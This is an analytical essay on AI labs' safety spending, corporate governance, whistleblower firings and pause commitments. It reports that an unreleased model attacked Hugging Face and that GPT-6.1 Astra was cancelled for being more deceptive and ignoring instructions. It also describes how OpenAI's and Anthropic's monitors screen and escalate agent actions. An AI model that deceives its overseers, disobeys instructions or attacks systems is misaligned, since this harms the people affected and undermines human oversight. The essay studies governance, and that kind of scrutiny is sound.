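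"Safety" is also a broad word here, covering alignment, monitoring, safeguards and security. Some of the security work protects model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from thieves who might run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic also wants to protect its "algorithmic secrets", and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work reduces risk, but any company with valuable secrets and rivals would want to do it. If most of the 100 went to security, the number of people studying whether Claude has the values Anthropic intended might hardly change.

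### The missing dollar figure

Anthropic did not say in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research, and described the returns on that spending as unclear. A share sale is one of the few occasions when a private company has to disclose its finances. The draft had roughly 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business, but this is weak evidence of engagement with safety, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

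The available figures give a rough upper limit on Anthropic's spending on safety computing. If the 6% from July had applied throughout the first half of 2026, and if all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending had been for research, safety computing would have cost about $540 million in those six months. Some of that spending went to serving customers, so the true cost by Anthropic's own definition must have been lower. This excludes salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety research.

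In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic's public prospectus is written in a way that plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is meant for investors, many of whom would see such costs as a drawback, so a company may say less about its safety spending there than in its essays, even when it spends a lot.

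### Paying to watch the models

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a system to monitor its riskiest work, introduced after the attack on Hugging Face. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra computing.

The system first uses detectors that need little computing power to examine a model's internal activity token by token. Anything suspicious goes to a series of increasingly powerful AI agents, which investigate and decide what to do. OpenAI made the system compulsory for all use of Astra, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is added to the computing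 power that runs the monitored models and is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, although the article's own headline says that AI companies are devoting 20% of their resources to alignment.

If the monitored work were a quarter of everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would add 5 units to every 100, or a little under 5% of the new total. If OpenAI monitored everything, the share would rise to 20 units out of 120, or 17%. Monitoring is not safety research in the sense of the 2023 pledge, because it checks existing models and does not look for ways to align future ones. Its advantage over the pledge is that the amount of monitoring is proportional to the work it covers, so when OpenAI doubles its risky training, it has to double the monitoring too.

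Computing power taken away from a dangerous model doesn't necessarily go to safety. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments because of its possible hacking ability. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI says computing power stays valuable and moves to other uses. Some of those uses may have been safety research, but the figures divide the chips by model, not by purpose.

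### When AI does the research

Comparing headcounts means assuming that one researcher does roughly as much work as another, which becomes doubtful when each directs a group of AI agents. In September 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI reported that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, and Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, where "led" means that it could complete most of a task from a brief instruction under human oversight.

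If agents help all researchers equally, the share of research effort that goes to safety doesn't change. For example, if 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety and agents make everyone four times as productive, safety still gets 10% of the effort. But if only the capability researchers have agents, they do the work of 3,600 people, and safety's share falls to 2.7% with the same staff. Anthropic's 12% figure suggests that its safety researchers are at least not being left out, although it measures computing power, not results.

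The size of the multiplier is very uncertain. Anthropic's engineers each contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic allowed to review internal data, concluded that the company was developing AI only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and METR's figure is much more relevant to whether a safety team can keep up.

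Anthropic has tested directly whether agents can do safety research. In April 2026 it gave Claude-powered agents an unsolved safety problem, apparently a close relative of the one in Superalignment's 2023 paper, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing. The score was the fraction of the gap between a weak and a strong model that a method recovered:

$$\frac{\text{score reached} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

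Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models in about a week. The agents recovered 97%. If the weak model scored 60 on a test and the strong one 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

The agents designed all their own experiments, but they had 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a normal week. Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which is a large part of research, and many safety problems have no agreed score. Anthropic acknowledged that the findings did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. The experiment therefore shows that agents can quickly improve a score on a well-defined safety problem, but not that they can replace a safety team.

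Still, if agents can do even this part of the work, safety teams are beginning to depend on computing power for labour as well as for experiments. When OpenAI's managers refused Superalignment's requests for computing power in 2023 and 2024, the team lost experiments. A team denied computing power now would also lose most of its agents, and its headcount would not reflect that loss.

People remain hard to replace at judging what the agents are doing. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and its automatic monitor blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed records of the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. More agents will probably produce more such cases, and Anthropic will then need more reviewers unless it raises the threshold for human review or lets AI judge more of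 the cases. The number of people who do this work would be more informative to publish than a count of "safety staff" that includes everyone who fixes security holes.

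## Who can stop a project: owners, boards and safety committees

Money and staff can help a developer find a danger, but someone still has to act on it. Suppose a tester discovers a week before launch that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations. She tells her manager, who tells an internal safety committee. The committee advises the chief executive, who decides whether to launch. The board of directors can overrule or fire the chief executive. Whoever holds the votes, usually the shareholders, can replace the board.

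Anyone in the chain of command can object to a launch, but people higher up can ignore the objection. A halt holds only if nobody who wants the launch can overrule or remove the people who ordered it. To stop a project, people therefore need information, since directors who hear only from the chief executive may never learn of a danger. They need the legal authority to give orders, not just advise. They need independence, because it is hard to vote for a delay that would make your own shares worth much less. They also need protection from removal, or the order will last only until someone replaces them.

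Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't make a company's directors accountable to the public or change their incentives. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

In 2023 OpenAI's board seemed unusually powerful. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Sam Altman had helped design this structure to protect OpenAI's decisions from market pressure.

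On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director, told him on a video call. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, according to Mint's *Three senior OpenAI researchers resign after CEO Sam Altman ousted*. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that night. Three senior researchers also resigned that night, including Jakub Pachocki, who is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

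Altman had clashed with directors, Sutskever in particular, over how fast to develop generative AI, how to sell it and how to limit its harm, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Mint. But the specific complaints that later emerged were about honesty. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises reports that Altman had misled one director into thinking that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner off the board. Sutskever had reportedly collected 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

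The board gave in within five days, after about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring Altman back, and Microsoft and other investors pressured the board. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board. An investigation later found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", although Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

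OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to fire Altman, the chief executive, and the outside directors held no shares in the company. If they were right that he had not been candid with them, they lacked information, because they relied on him for much of what they knew. Their biggest weakness was that they could be forced out. No shareholder could vote against them, but they could not run an AI laboratory if nearly all its staff left.

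Many of those employees held valuable shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, so the letter may have reflected self-interest as well as loyalty to Altman. The directors also never explained themselves clearly, which gave staff little reason to put the company at risk for them.

The November 2023 crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project, because the directors weren't trying to stop one. Delaying a single model by three months, with test results to justify it, would have threatened far fewer people's interests and might well have succeeded. But a chief executive determined to launch could have responded by threatening to leave and take the staff with him, and the directors would then have been in the same position as they were during the crisis.

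The failed firing may also have left fewer people at OpenAI to object the next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained by August 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He didn't think the others had coordinated their departures, and described people "individually giving up".

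### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns only about a quarter of the new public benefit corporation, but it appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. It also kept the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of foundation board members. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, this committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair is not a director of the company but may attend its board meetings as an observer.

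These terms fix some of what went wrong in 2023. The committee can stop one model without firing anyone, its chair can hear what the company's directors are told, and shareholders can't vote its members out. The committee's independence is more doubtful, because most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. A director on both boards who had approved the company's growth plan would have to obstruct that plan to stop a project.

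The two state attorneys general gave the safety committee a written agreement, which the 2023 board lacked, and they could go to court if the company ignored a halt. The agreement would also make it much harder for an investor or employee to argue that the committee was exceeding its powers. But the attorneys general couldn't protect the committee from the kind of revolt that defeated the 2023 board.

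The committee's explicit power is to halt releases, which would have been too late to stop unreleased models from attacking Hugging Face. Outsiders also don't know how often the committee acts. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired it at the time of the restructuring, declined to tell reporters whether it had ever held up a model.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. TIME reports that during OpenAI's 2023 crisis, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't.

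Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's board chose the first five. The trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and, together with a private sale to other companies, raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The prospectus describes five classes of share, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explain:

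| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company made up of the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

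The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders' share decides the election of the other three. The founders decide how to use that share by majority vote, with one vote each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined, and if only three founders remained, two would be enough. The founders lose the share only after there have been fewer than three of them for 90 consecutive days and another 450 days have passed.

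Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't order a halt, and according to NDTV Profit it can't fire the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly either. If Amodei wanted to launch a dangerous model, the trustees would first have to find out. They would then have to persuade the directors they had elected to stop it, or replace them with people who would. Those directors would have to win a board vote and, if Amodei still refused, fire him. The model could easily be launched before they finished. The threat of removal may work better than this procedure, because it gives directors a reason to ask about dangers early.

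The trustees' access to information is also limited. Anthropic must notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, but an ordinary model launch might not qualify. In 2023 Anthropic said that it expected the trust to concentrate on long-range issues such as catastrophic risk and to stay out of day-to-day decisions. The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan must know a lot about testing dangerous products, but neither man made his career in AI safety, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff to interpret test results. thezvi thinks that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He also notes that one of the trust's four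 board seats works differently from the other three. That could matter in a dispute, because the board has seven seats and the trust would lose its majority without that one.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the trust gained power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, justified this by arguing that the need for commitment would grow as the technology became more powerful. The AI Lab Watch post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The same writer later obtained the company's founding documents from the state of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*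 that they gave the voting thresholds for changing the trust but did not resolve these concerns.

At that time the obvious threat to the trust was a large investor such as Google or Amazon. Since the listing, the threat has come from inside the company. The big partners' shares mostly carry no votes, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders, including Amodei, and the employees can together overrule the trust. If they agreed that the trustees were wrong, they could overrule them legally without threatening to quit, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to reverse their board's decision.

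The founders' control does have one advantage for safety, because they can stop a project and accept the losses without worrying that investors will vote them out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The structure offers much less protection if the founders decide to go ahead.

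Anthropic's contracts limit how long any halt could last, whichever directors its trustees elect. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. That would cover the first year's commitments almost twice over with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. A halt of several months looks affordable, but if Anthropic stopped selling its models permanently, it would go bankrupt unless its suppliers released it from the contracts.

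### When one person or one parent company has the votes

Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation above it. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's management, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google reportedly ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis may have a great deal of influence over whether to launch a model, but only as long as Google allows it.

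Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and he holds about 60% of its votes. Other shareholders can raise safety problems at the annual meeting, but they can't win a vote he opposes. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise such issues.

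Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, but gave up that status in 2024 while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June in an offering that concentrated power in Musk's hands.

Giving up benefit-corporation status probably changed little at xAI, because the status is useful only if directors disagree with the owner and can keep their seats when they do. The merger with SpaceX may matter more, because xAI's safety decisions are now a small part of the business of a much larger company, whose directors also oversee rockets and satellites.

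A controlling owner can also stop a project faster than any committee. Zuckerberg or Musk could cancel a model immediately, and no investor could reverse the decision. But if the owner underestimates the danger or doesn't care about it, he can overrule anyone else in the company who tries to halt the project.

### Safety bodies inside the companies

Most decisions about models never reach a board, so internal safety committees matter more from week to week. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of dangerous-capability tests and recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide, and can reject its recommendation. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to assess nine AI companies, recommends removing the leaders' power to reject the group's recommendations.

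There is a case for letting leaders keep the power to overrule their safety advisers. Advisers responsible only for safety have little reason to approve a risky launch, and someone also has to weigh the benefits. A better rule might keep this power but require leaders to give the board their reasons in writing each time they use it. Directors could then see every case in which the chief executive had accepted a risk that the advisers had not.

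Anthropic gives the job to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 version of its safety framework, the officer and the chief executive together decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a model to go ahead, then inform the board and the trust. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, took over the post that year. He is well informed, as a scientist who helped build the models, and he has authority. He would be hard to sideline because he also has a vote on how to use the founders' controlling share.

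Kaplan has a financial interest in avoiding delays. Financial Express lists his holding at about 242 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. He and the other founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens this incentive but leaves him with about $4 billion. The members of OpenAI's safety committee know less about each model than he does, but they have less to lose from a delay.

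Outsiders know even less about the other companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute recommends that DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and establish clear decision-making authority. DeepMind may have an effective procedure that it hasn't described, but a clear public account would also help staff who might need to use the procedure in a hurry. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and it urges DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral to publish a governance structure.

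### OpenAI moves its safety teams into research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff in a memo that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. *Wired* first reported the changes, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* summarises its report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told *Wired* that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the change as part of a long series of departures and safety-team closures.

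Chen has a point about information. A safety team that first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except approve it or oppose the launch, while one that works with the researchers can change how they train it. But working this closely makes the team less independent. When the same executive is responsible for research progress and safety, she has to settle conflicts between the two herself, and people above her may never hear about them.

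A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The two accounts may differ over what counts as disbanding, since a company can spread a team's members across other departments while keeping the team's name and head. Outsiders who see only the organisation chart would struggle to tell whether this had happened.

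The best evidence for the new arrangement is that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests and had been more deceptive. So safety staff could still find a serious problem under the new structure, and leaders acted on it. But the model also frequently ignored instructions, which would have annoyed customers, so the cancellation doesn't show whether leaders would stop a dangerous model that worked perfectly.

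### What staff can say, and to whom

Employees often learn of a danger first, but they have the least authority to stop a project. They can raise the danger with their managers, then with the board, and finally with officials or the public, at greater risk to their jobs each time.

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Transformer reports that Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI in future. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public. Anthropic promised in its 2024 safety framework not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also promised to let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously and to send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer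 to the board.

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy a reasonably good score in its index, but concluded that Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute also called on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai to create and publicise whistleblowing policies.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has barred developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the authority to deal with it. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack.

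### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation. He wrote that the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which "was my job". Balesni gives a similar account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), saying OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking the company's intellectual property. Korbak believes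 the real reason for his own firing was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that they feared OpenAI's comments about the dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking freely. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, but gave no further details.

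Both sides may be describing the same events, since an employee who gives an evaluator more than the rules allow may be breaking them and also helping the evaluator find a danger. OpenAI has good reasons to control what leaves the company, because some of its secrets would help hackers or rivals. But if the rules are vague, managers can apply them selectively to people they find inconvenient. OpenAI had also reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Without the messages the three sent, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

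The committee could ask to see those messages. It is well placed to settle the dispute because the researchers addressed their letter to it and its chair doesn't sit on the company's board. If it published even a short finding on which rule the three had broken, remaining staff would know what they could safely tell an evaluator. Until then, the cautious choice for them is to say less, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

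### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. thezvi credits him with prompting other employees to speak out. His resignation counts against the view that Anthropic's structure has solved the problem, because he objected to the race itself, and a trust that oversees one company can't stop the others from racing.

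David Robinson's criticism was more practical. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. He resigned at the end of September and published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He mainly objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*, he argued that this method allows failures by design, and that they become more serious as the models become more capable.

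Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports OpenAI's reply that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That reply didn't address his point about expertise, but Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, did, and he called the core of the critique "substantial and correct".

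Resigning gives outsiders information, and Robinson's account is unusually useful because he knew how OpenAI wrote its safety reports. But people who resign lose whatever influence they had over the next launch, and their employer chooses their replacements.

### Does culture matter more than structure?

Robinson argues that people need to look beyond rules and laws to companies' culture. thezvi goes further, arguing that no rules will work without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get around them will succeed. OpenAI's 2023 board crisis supports this. The directors had all the legal power they needed but lost to the employees, most of whom cared more about getting Altman back than about learning why the board had fired him.

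The same events also show how much a company's culture depends on its governance structure. Employees learn what a company values partly by watching whom it promotes and fires, and the people with formal power make those decisions. If the directors had won, the people who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 might have stayed, and newcomers would have learned that the board could act. Instead, about half of the AGI safety researchers left within a year.

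Culture is also very hard to judge from outside. The rules for electing four of Anthropic's directors are public, but outsiders can't check whether a nervous engineer there feels able to delay a launch. thezvi thinks Anthropic's culture is much better than OpenAI's, though still inadequate, a view he bases largely on conversations with staff. He may be right, but Anthropic has thousands of employees, and he has recently met some who he thinks don't share its safety culture.

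Robinson's examples don't support putting culture first. Nuclear plants and airports have strong safety cultures, but regulators can also shut them down, and Robinson accepts that stronger incentives must come from outside AI companies. An airline captain who refuses to take off in a storm relies partly on colleagues who respect caution and partly on laws that make the decision hers. A tester at OpenAI or Anthropic can report a danger but has no comparable power to stop a launch.

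## Promises to test, restrict or pause

Companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promise certain steps if a model turns out to have them. They do this partly to settle disputes in advance, before anyone knows how much money the model will be worth. Otherwise, a tester who finds a danger a week before launch has to argue with colleagues who have already planned the launch.

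### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A framework starts with a dangerous capability, such as hacking, and an account of how it could cause serious harm. The company sets a threshold, a level of that capability at which its usual precautions are no longer enough. Its staff then test each new model. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft. Finally, someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

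The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

This is fairly specific, but it isn't a pass mark. OpenAI doesn't define how many systems count as "many", and testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Suppose that a model succeeds at a certain attack with probability $p$ each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so to rule out a success rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, testers need

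$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

failures and no successes. That means 299 failed attempts to rule out a success rate of 1%, and nearly 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. An attacker who could run the model 10,000 times would expect ten successes even at 0.1%. Testers may also have worse tools than the attacker, in which case their failures prove even less.

This helps to explain why OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and treated the model as if it might be. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new, stronger controls. On 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, it said Astra was its first model at the Critical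 level for hacking. It began releasing the model two days later, in a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

Readers of the phrase "halt further development" might have expected a longer stop. OpenAI could argue that the framework requires a halt only until the safeguards are ready, and that they were. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had reached it and judged the safeguards, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about whether it followed its own rule.

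### Five companies' rules

Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Company and text | How measurable is the threshold? | Who decides? | What releases the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Mostly a judgement about whether there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Losing a "significant lead" over rivals |
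| OpenAI, April 2025 | Described in words, with some detail | Company leaders, whom the board's safety committee can overrule | A rival releasing a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Described in words, mainly as help that could lead to severe harm | Internal safety bodies, though it is unclear which can halt a release | Possibly, other developers not adopting similar rules |
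| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes | Senior leaders | The catastrophe being possible without Meta's model |
| xAI, August 2025 | Partly numerical | Company staff and leaders | Little to be released from, since it makes no general promise to pause development |

xAI has the most measurable thresholds and they are among the least demanding. One is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests on xAI's tests. Another is that it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Outsiders could check this rule easily, if xAI gave them access to the model, but it is hard to see what risk it would prevent.

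The word "uniquely" gives Meta a good deal of freedom. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same damage, Meta's model is no longer what makes the catastrophe possible, but it may still make the catastrophe more likely.

OpenAI's exception has more conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards because of a rival, OpenAI must confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, since outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the exception. After the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

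### How the pause commitments weakened

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outpaced its capacity to follow the required safety procedures. OpenAI's first framework, from that December, allowed the company to keep developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was High or lower, and to release it only if that risk was Medium or lower. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five in the table, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

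Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which has grown with each major revision. In 2023 it applied to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promises to hold back a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. The exception can now apply when a competitor is close behind, even if that competitor isn't behaving dangerously.

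The experts who assessed nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios also notes that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns bear on how bad they think the changes are, but much less on whether the changes happened, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

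### Does it help to stop alone?

The companies' main defence is that stopping alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer pauses and its rivals don't, the rivals end up with the most capable models, the customers and eventually the researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extends this argument to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

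Whether this argument works depends on how much a careful company improves its rivals' behaviour. Suppose that one careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and two careless ones add 3 points each, for a total of about 7. If the careful one stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 6. But if its rivals become less careful because it no longer embarrasses them or publishes safety methods for them to copy, an extra half point of risk from each would cancel the gain.

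Amodei believes that Anthropic has this sort of influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and OpenAI did match one of Anthropic's promises in September. But a strong competitor also makes its rivals hurry. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the "top" of the safety race is inadequate. On his view, the careful company's 1 point is an underestimate because it should include some of the risk from the other companies.

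Even if the companies are right about stopping alone, the "significant lead" exception is a strange way to deal with the problem. It frees Anthropic from its promise when competitors are closely matched, which is when the risk is highest in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AGI race. If two companies with this exception were level, neither would have to stop, even if both wanted to. A promise to pause if certain rivals also paused would answer the objection much better. A company would give up nothing if its rivals refused, and the rivals would have a reason to accept. Companies that agreed on this would have to be careful about competition law, and Amodei has suggested a limited exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

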